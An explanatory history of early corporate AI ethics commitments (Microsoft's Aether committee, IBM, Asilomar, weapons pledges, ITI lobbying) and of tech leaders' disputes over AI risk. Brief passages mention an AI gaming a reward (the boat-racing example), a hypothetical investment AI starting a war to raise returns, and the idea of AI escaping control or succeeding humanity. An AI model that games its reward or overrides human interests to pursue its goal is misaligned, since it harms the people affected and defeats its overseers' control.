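Nadella offered these as goals for industry and society to debate, so they did not commit Microsoft to anything. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft's CEO Calls for Accountable AI* found his concerns "noble and rational" but late, because software was already shaping daily life.

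When Quartz asked in September what Microsoft had done since the essay, Nadella said his first task was to make its developers aware of the principles. He compared them to design principles for a good user interface and did not want to "keep a score card". He accepted that Microsoft was accountable for bias in its image recognition, as it was for bugs, and promised to retrain the system if anyone found a fault. But he said the company would not act as "censors" of what customers did with its tools. On that view, Microsoft would have to fix facial recognition that misidentified black people but could ignore police who used an accurate version to follow protesters.

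### The Aether committee

Microsoft began to examine its customers' plans. Eric Horvitz and the company's president, Brad Smith, founded an internal committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Horvitz's *Aether Committee* gives 2016 as the founding date and describes 2017 as the committee's first year. The committee's members came from across the company and included specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy.

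In 2017 one of Aether's working groups proposed a test for deciding which products and sales needed a special review. Microsoft still uses it with little change. A use of AI is "sensitive" if there is a significant probability that using or misusing it would do any of the following:

1. cause someone serious physical or psychological injury;
2. affect someone's legal position or chances in life, such as their immigration status or access to credit, work or housing;
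3. restrict someone's human rights, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly.

Reviewers would normally examine software that helps a bank choose borrowers, but not software that recommends films. They studied each sensitive case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the team involved. They took new or difficult cases to the full committee. If a question remained, the committee presented Microsoft's senior leaders with several options and the drawbacks of each, and the leaders made the final decision.

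GeekWire reported that Horvitz said in a 2018 lecture that Aether "has teeth" and that Microsoft had cut off significant sales over concerns about abuse. CIO Dive wrote that the company had "systematically terminated" sales to customers who violated its human rights commitments, then added a clarification and a statement from Microsoft. On his own page, Horvitz claims only that the company declined or limited specific deals where the risks were high.

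Horvitz did not name the customers in his lecture or on his page, but Smith described a few cases at a Stanford conference in April 2019. According to Reuters, Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. The company thought the software would misidentify women and minorities too often, because its makers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft did sell the technology to an American prison, where it expected the use to be limited and to improve safety.

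Aether could affect Microsoft's revenue by helping to stop a sale, which none of the public lists of principles could do by themselves. But the public had to rely on Microsoft's account of how often this happened. The review panel at DeepMind Health, by contrast, could publish whatever it found but could not stop a project.

In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, and Aether became an advisory body. Aether studied GPT-4, for example, months before the model's general release. Microsoft traces its current six principles, published in 2018, to those in Nadella's 2016 essay. The Office of Responsible AI then wrote a standard that turns the six principles into specific requirements for product teams.

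### IBM's three principles

Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, announced three principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). Unlike Nadella, she made promises on behalf of her company. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* gives the full text of the principles. "Cognitive" was IBM's word for AI products such as Watson, which it sold to hospitals, banks and other organisations.

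The first principle, purpose, was that IBM's AI would "augment human intelligence" and remain under human control. IBM predicted that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", which let it leave the loss of control out of its principles. Under the second principle, transparency, IBM promised to say when and why it was using AI, where the main data and expertise came from, and how it had trained its systems. The third was to help workers and students gain the skills to use AI.

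In the transparency principle, IBM also promised that clients would own their data and business models. This was useful to a bank worried about sharing its data with IBM, but not to the bank's customers. IBM now lists the ownership of data and insights as one of its three principles, replacing the one on skills.

According to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, Rometty said in Davos that "there will be regulations and rules," and she did not present the principles as a substitute for law.

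### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, produced the most ambitious list of the period. In January 2017 it brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met in 2009, and asked them to agree on principles for AI.

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers chose the Asilomar AI Principles. They condensed opinions from published reports into a draft, then revised it after surveying the people who planned to attend. At the conference, small groups discussed each principle and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then polled attendees on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support, which left 23 principles.

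This method made the list a credible record of what the participants agreed on, but it also favoured vague wording. If a hundred people voted, 11 could remove a principle, so one that would have cost a few companies a lot of money was unlikely to survive.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles: five on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The last group distinguishes the list from those of Microsoft and IBM. Signatories agreed that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, that systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be under strict controls, and that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

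The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google Brain, Tom Gruber of Apple, and Elon Musk. Guruduth Banavar and Francesca Rossi of IBM also signed, in the same month that IBM ruled out AI with independent agency. The number of signatories eventually reached 5,720. As with the 2015 open letter, people signed as individuals.

People who signed still disagreed about the danger. One principle was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, and said he worried much more about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same principle as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible.

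The organisers called the principles "aspirational goals", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The principles had some influence on politicians. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, and the State Assembly discussed them again in its analysis of a later resolution.

### Two principles under the same questions

IBM's promise of transparency and the fifth Asilomar principle, on avoiding a race, show how differently such texts could work. The table compares the two on four questions.

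| Question | IBM: say when AI is in use, what it learned from and how | Asilomar: teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | IBM | All teams developing AI, though only individuals signed |
| What would count as a breach? | Selling a system without explaining its main sources of data | Unclear, since there were no agreed standards |
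| Who decides? | IBM, unless a client or reporter finds out | Nobody |
| What follows? | Bad publicity, or a legal claim if a contract contains the promise | Nothing |

IBM's principle was clearer, and a case that might have tested it arose within 18 months. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that doctors had trained Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, largely on a small number of invented patients. Some of its recommendations were unsafe. Whether IBM broke its principle depends on what it had told each hospital about the training. IBM had not appointed anyone to investigate this, so the principle made no visible difference.

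The Asilomar principle was much harder to enforce but addressed a bigger problem. A single company cannot prevent the kind of race Bostrom had warned about just by behaving well. The signatories were right that rivals would have to cooperate, but they did not say how a company could show that it was cooperating, or what the others should do if it stopped.

### Letters against autonomous weapons

People from the companies asked for a law on one subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind in an open letter released at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large research meeting. They feared an arms race and thought such weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy.

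Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Hassabis, Horvitz and Facebook's Yann LeCun among the signatories. Musk also signed. He and LeCun disagreed about the long-term danger of AI, but people could oppose autonomous weapons without believing in superintelligence.

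Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who had released the first letter, organised a second in August 2017, addressed to the United Nations. This time he asked founders and heads of companies to sign. They wrote that, as "companies building the technologies" that others might turn into weapons, they felt "especially responsible". The institute's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) reports that founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies from 26 countries signed.

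Most of the companies represented in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) were small, though the signatories included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman for DeepMind, and Elon Musk for SpaceX and Tesla. No one signed for Google itself, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Amazon or Apple. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google but signed as the founder of DNNresearch, a company he had sold to Google.

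The second letter was also more cautious than reports of it suggested. Fortune (2017) pointed out that the request for a ban was in the press release. In the letter, the signatories only asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They offered technical advice but did not promise to keep their own companies out of the weapons business.

In July 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. It signed as an organisation, and its three founders also signed individually. The pledge was specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach, but it provided for no inspector or penalty. DeepMind would now find it hard to know whether it was keeping the pledge, because Google has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks.

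Governments moved slowly. The UN talks were due to open on 21 August 2017, the day after the institute published the second letter, but organisers cancelled the meeting because a few countries had not paid their contributions. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drawing up international rules. They gave experts two years to write a text and have not decided whether it will be binding.

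### What the industry asked of governments

The companies wanted fewer rules for their ordinary products. In the summer of 2016 the White House held workshops on AI and invited written comments, receiving 161. IBM told officials that it preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because it aimed to extend human expertise, not replicate it. The commenters included academics and campaigners as well as companies. According to the White House's October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, their general view was that broad regulation of AI would be unwise at that point and that the government should adapt existing rules where necessary.

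A year later two industry documents appeared within about a week. The chip maker Intel (2017) published the first, a policy paper that gave governments five principles: encourage innovation, protect employment and welfare, make data easier to use, rethink privacy, and require accountability. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, presented them as a basis for debate among policymakers and the public (Rao, in *Intel Recommends Public Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence*).

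Intel accepted more oversight than most companies. It wrote, "Oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI." It supported comprehensive privacy laws and wanted organisations to be able to show regulators that they had proper procedures for using AI responsibly. It also wanted governments to decide which AI systems must be able to explain their decisions. Intel admitted that this would be difficult because some programs had hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters and nobody could trace how they reached a particular result.

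These duties would have fallen mainly on companies that built and used AI systems, while Intel sold chips to all of them. Intel's other requests included public money for AI research and fewer restrictions on moving data between countries, both of which would have increased demand for chips.

The second document came from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* dates it to 24 October 2017. In it, the industry committed to "promoting the responsible use and development of AI", according to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017).

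The members recognised a responsibility to build principles into their technology "beyond compliance with existing laws", according to 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. They promised to take steps against "reasonably predictable misuse". Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* reports that they would also test for harmful bias and look for a "reasonable accountability framework" to settle who was liable when a machine made a decision.

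In return, they asked governments to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede AI. They also asked them to protect source code and proprietary algorithms, warning that failing to do so could create a security risk. Such protection may reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder for a regulator to find out why a system had rejected someone for a loan.

The two halves of the document were in tension, because the companies promised to do more than the law required and then asked lawmakers to be slow to require more. A company that broke the promise would break no law. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Gizmodo that self-regulation had "no teeth" if a company broke ranks, and compared it to letting the fox guard the henhouse. He also thought that regulating too early could lock in the wrong standards, which supports part of ITI's argument. Intel belonged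 to ITI and presumably saw no conflict between the two documents, since regulators can oversee AI under existing laws. But the documents gave lawmakers quite different impressions of how much oversight the industry would welcome.

Gizmodo also criticised the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) for leaving the funding of AI safety research out of its principles. A year later, when the American government asked for advice on updating its research plan, ITI (2018) recommended more public spending on research into accountability, safety, fairness and privacy, but did not offer any funding from its members.

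It also suggested quarterly meetings between government and industry, and voluntary standards under which companies would mostly vouch for their own compliance. It asked for one new law, a national privacy act, because California had just passed its own and other states might follow. A national act would spare companies from following many different rules. Depending on its terms, it might also have replaced California's law with a weaker one.

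### Whether principles change conduct

By 2019, enough organisations had published principles for researchers to study them as a group. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments, professional societies and others. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. The table shows the paper's counts beside examples from the texts of 2016 and 2017.

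| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | An earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | IBM's promise to say when it uses AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Nadella's rule against bias |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | ITI's promise to prevent predictable misuse |
| Responsibility | 60 | Nadella's rule that people can undo harm |
| Privacy | 47 | Intel's support for privacy laws |

Some of the agreement was only in wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed widely in what they meant by each principle, why it mattered and how to apply it. For example, a lender often cannot satisfy both demographic parity and Hardt and colleagues' equality of opportunity, and the principle "be fair" alone does not help it choose between them.

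The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt (2019) explained why such lists might not work in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics, which do influence doctors, so he asked what medicine had that AI development lacked. He found four differences:

- **A common aim:** doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
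- **A professional tradition:** medicine has long-established ideas of what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared history of this kind.
- **Tested methods:** doctors have practical ways to turn principles into decisions about patients, and AI developers have few.
- **Accountability:** a doctor who behaves badly can face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise, while a developer needs no licence.

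Mittelstadt's argument is a strong one against relying on principles alone, though not against having them. Microsoft's later standard and reviews supplied part of what Mittelstadt found missing, because they were methods for applying principles to particular products. But the developers still worked for Microsoft, and only Microsoft could penalise a team that ignored the standard or the reviews.

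In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the weakest kind of commitment, a written code without enforcement. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 hypothetical work situations. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computing professionals, and found no significant difference between their decisions and those of a control group.

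Codes may still have an effect that the experiment missed. It had only 168 participants, so it could have failed to detect a small effect, and people may answer questions about invented situations differently from how they behave at work. Participants read the code once, with no training, colleagues or manager to reinforce it, but most developers would have come across Nadella's essay or the Asilomar principles in the same way. If people who had just read a code answered no differently from those who had not, a list of principles on a company's website was unlikely to have much influence without a procedure for applying it.

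### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its own principles on 7 June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google had already decided not to renew the contract when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the principles, which set seven goals for AI, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias.

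These resembled other companies' principles, but Pichai added four kinds of AI that Google would not build:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people;
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's ban on weapons was much more precise than anything in the lists of 2016 and 2017. It named the company it applied to, and an outsider could recognise a clear breach, such as a contract to build a targeting system for missiles. It allowed other military work, and Pichai said that Google would continue to help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Google decided for itself which projects the principles allowed, and it set no penalty for breaking them.

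The principles seem to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The second reason makes it hard to know how much money Google gave up for its principles.

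On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four bans from its website, after six years and eight months. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security, among other things. In place of the bans, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

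Hassabis and Manyika had a reasonable case for changing the policy. After 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and many people who disliked the idea of AI weapons in peacetime thought that democracies under attack should have them. But a promise that a company can drop when circumstances change gives little protection to the people who relied on it. Google needed nobody's consent to remove the bans and gave the public no notice. The replacement policy is also much harder to break, because Google decides what oversight is appropriate.

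The published pledge still had an advantage over the private promise that Hassabis had obtained in 2014, because reporters noticed on the same day that Google had removed the bans, and employees and human rights groups could object. But they could not stop Google from signing its agreement 14 months later to supply the Pentagon with AI for any lawful purpose.

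## Disagreement among technology leaders over whether AI was dangerous

People who signed the same letters and principles often disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders thought that very capable AI might escape human control. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and several leading researchers considered this fear premature or even harmful. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accepted that machines might one day surpass people but did not see why that would be bad. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

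### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Musk learned to worry about AI from Demis Hassabis. Walter Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) reports that the two met at a conference in 2012. When Hassabis visited SpaceX, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk soon invested $5 million in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, to monitor its work. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the biggest risk of the century.

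Musk and Hassabis agreed that AI was dangerous but wanted opposite remedies. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team, like the Manhattan Project, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Musk did not trust a single team, least of all one that Page owned. In late 2013 he tried to raise money to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 email in which Musk told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

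Musk and Page had been friends for years and often argued about AI late at night. In Isaacson's account, the worst quarrel came at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards machines might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. When he called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

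Musk gave a starker version in court in April 2026. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Max Tegmark's account of a debate between the two is milder, since it attributes to Page a view that one can hold without wanting people to die out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Tegmark describing Page's position as "digital utopianism", the belief that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

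*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", and dated the conversation to 2015. Other accounts place it at his 44th birthday party. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, four days after agreeing to Sam Altman's plan for a new laboratory, so a quarrel at that party probably did not inspire OpenAI, though an earlier one may have.

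If a machine were conscious and could enjoy its life or suffer, it would be hard to explain why its life mattered less just because it was not human. That is a reason to treat such machines well, but it does not make it acceptable for them to replace people who want to stay alive. Nor does anyone know how to check whether a machine is conscious, so people could give way to successors that felt nothing. Even so, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of letting AI succeed humanity, a view Page held, has gradually gained momentum.

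### Musk and Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his house in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014, along with Yann LeCun and three other people from Facebook. They tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. LeCun told Metz that Musk answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

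In February 2016 Zuckerberg told a German newspaper that Musk's fears were "hysterical". He argued that machines would overtake people only if people programmed them to, as summarised in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2016). He thought an AI disaster was much less likely than one from disease or violence, and he praised a system that he said could diagnose skin cancer on a phone as well as the best dermatologist. At an industry conference that month he added that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). When The New York Times asked Musk for a response, he called powerful technology a "double-edged sword" and cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

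Zuckerberg was wrong to rely on programmers' intentions. OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles, hit walls and ram other boats because that earned points. This was a harmless case of reward hacking, but nobody had programmed the boat to do it.

The dispute became a public quarrel in July 2017, when Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He had earlier given the example of an investment fund's AI that was told only to maximise the value of its portfolio and might do so by buying shares in arms makers, betting against consumer companies and starting a war.

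During a live video on 23 July, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears. He replied that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible". He argued, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017), that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Two days later, Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post about the benefits of AI that mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, interpreted the post as a reply to Musk.

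A technology that prevents deaths saves fewer lives if it arrives later. Musk made this argument himself in 2018, when he complained to reporters that they ignored the deaths self-driving cars could prevent. But this is an argument only against slowing AI down. The 2015 open letter called for more safety research, which need not delay self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. A government could also restrict work on superintelligence and still allow software that reads medical scans.

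### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, made the best-known case for ignoring the long-term risk. He compared trying to prevent evil AI to fighting "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people might face either problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng explained why he thought human-level AI was so far off. Translation programs had read far more text than a person could in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He worried more about job losses. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". By March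 2017 he was saying that people used such hype to "whitewash" job losses, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

LeCun took a milder position. According to a forum user's summary in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said that human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues once it was near, and that people should discuss those issues but not act on them yet. This position was consistent with signing an open letter that asked only for research.

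Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A chess program can beat any person without pursuing any other goal. Intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies have good commercial reasons to combine them and now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

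### What AI researchers believed

Etzioni tried to settle the disagreement in 2016 by asking 193 fellows of the field's main scientific society when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

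Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive but treated the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had answered "more than 25 years". The Future of Humanity Institute notes that Etzioni responded constructively and apologised.

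A larger survey did ask about danger. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote in mid-2016 to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. The questions concerned machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years and 10% within nine.

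Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These were the median answers, which do not have to add up to 100%:

| Effect on humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| Good on balance | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% |

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an argument by Russell that if designers give a powerful machine a goal that leaves out something people care about, the machine may sacrifice that thing completely to do slightly better at its goal. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems.

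The typical respondent was closest to LeCun, believing the problem was real but could wait. Nearly half still wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority. These answers support neither Musk's urgency nor Etzioni's claim in 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

The low response rate is a weakness, because people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country. The forecasts were less reliable, because respondents gave different dates depending on whether they were asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached or for the probability by a given year, although the two questions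 are logically equivalent.

### Whether a distant risk can wait

Ng's argument for waiting works only if people know roughly when dangerous AI will arrive. If developing a way to control it takes ten years and it is certain to be 40 years away, people can safely wait for 30. But the researchers in the survey gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within nine years. Anyone who believed them and thought the work would take that long had to start at once or accept more than a one-in-ten chance of being late.

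Experts were also poor at predicting progress. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said such a strong Go program was unlikely to exist. The survey's median forecasts were that AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for students, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. AI was producing major new proofs within ten years. As late as 2019, the researchers surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by 2060.

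Ng had better reason to doubt that anyone could do useful work so early. Some early safety research, such as the work on safe interruptibility, applied mainly to kinds of AI that companies later used less. But in June 2017, while Ng was still making his comparison with Mars, OpenAI and DeepMind published their method of learning from human preferences, which became a standard part of training chatbots. The comparison also fails because overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, leaving time to respond, whereas Bostrom feared that people might not get a second chance to control a superintelligent machine.

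### Whether it distracted from present harm

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft took the long-term risk seriously enough to study it but gave more weight to nearer problems and to the harm that delay would cause. Ng went further and said that fear of distant risks drew resources away from nearer ones. Spending on distant risks was too small for this to have happened on any scale by 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) estimates that the two main institutes in the field had annual budgets of about $1 million each. Even with Musk's whole $10 million gift, the total was about 0.14% of the $8.5 billion that technology giants spent on AI deals that year.

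Ng's argument that distant risks drew attention away from present ones was stronger. In July 2017 reporters covered two billionaires' argument about killer robots while Facebook was failing to deal with misinformation and the misuse of personal data. Nine months later Zuckerberg had to answer for both in Congress. But dismissing the distant risk had not made Zuckerberg more alert to the present ones, and DeepMind's founders, who worried about superintelligence, still mishandled the hospital records. A company could neglect present harm whatever its leaders thought about the future, so the distraction argument explains little about the companies' behavior.

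### How these views affected what companies signed

Leaders' opinions are easiest to see in the commitments that each organisation made by itself.

| Organisation | View of its leaders | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AI could escape human control | An ethics board and a contract covering AGI |
| OpenAI | Control of AI by one company was dangerous | A nonprofit that would share its benefits |
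| Google | Page welcomed machines that surpassed people | An ethics board, because DeepMind asked for one |
| Microsoft | Nearer harms deserved priority | Reviews of sensitive sales |
| IBM | AI would not become an independent agent | Principles on transparency, data and skills |
| Facebook | Fear of superintelligence was premature | Membership of the Partnership on AI |

Commercial interests may explain some of these choices just as well. IBM, for instance, sold AI to cautious businesses, so it had reason to promise them ownership of their data. The joint texts are much weaker evidence of what people believed, since Musk, Hassabis, LeCun and Horvitz all signed the open letter of January 2015.

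### Where they stood by 2026

Hassabis told Metz in 2018 that Musk and Zuckerberg both held extreme views, and that people should use the calm years "to prepare for when things get serious". By August 2026 he thought AGI was close, and he wanted an American standards body to govern the companies building it.

Zuckerberg changed course more than anyone. In July 2025 he announced that his company, now called Meta, would build superintelligence, and acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns. LeCun left Meta a few months later to start his own company. He still thought that language models would not lead to human-level AI and that fears of extinction were overblown.

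In April 2026, Musk told the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". In July he said that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then xAI, which he founded in 2023, was competing in that race. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that he was building a company "in the exact space" despite the risks he described.

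## The charge that corporate ethics served to avoid regulation

In 2018 and 2019 several academics argued that companies had taken up AI ethics to keep governments from regulating them. This is a charge of ethics washing, which means making ethical commitments to improve an image or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares the practice to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces the term to a May 2018 conference in Cambridge, where the legal scholar Chris Marsden used it.

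The charge has four steps:

1. Companies faced a real prospect of regulation.
2. Their ethics programmes made regulation look unnecessary, or at least less urgent.
3. The programmes had no power to stop a product.
4. So the programmes served the companies and not the public.

An ethics programme that cannot stop a product may still improve it, and the same programme can serve both a company and the public, so the critics' conclusion does not strictly follow. Critics also assume that the public would have got a good law sooner if the companies had done nothing, which is difficult to test.

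### The threat of regulation

American companies faced little risk of a general AI law when they began making these commitments. Some people in the industry worried about regulators in 2016, but most of the advice the White House received that year was against broad regulation. Some commitments could not have influenced lawmakers, such as DeepMind's ethics board, which Google kept so secret that it could hardly have reassured anyone.

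Pressure on technology companies grew in 2018. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at MIT, lists that year's controversies in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). They included the leak of Facebook users' data to a political firm, Google's Pentagon contract, Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police and Microsoft's contract with the US immigration authorities. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition.

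Companies announced many ethics projects in the same months. In May 2018 Facebook described a tool for finding bias, and IBM announced another that September. In March 2019 Amazon and the US government's National Science Foundation set up a $20 million research programme on fairness. The timing therefore supports the charge much better for the projects of 2018 and 2019 than for those of 2014 to 2017.

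### The European guidelines

The best evidence that a focus on ethics delayed legislation comes from the European Union (EU). In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it would write ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for companies to respect the Charter. People can go to court to enforce a fundamental right but not an ethical guideline. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not say what would trigger it. Wagner therefore expected these "potential" rights to become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

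The Commission gave the work to 52 experts. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Google, IBM and Nokia and three from lobby groups, but only four specialists in ethics. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and systems that hide that they are AI. Members from industry pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and it does not appear in the final version of April 2019. Metzinger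 (2019) had told an audience at the European Parliament in March that all the red lines had become negotiable.

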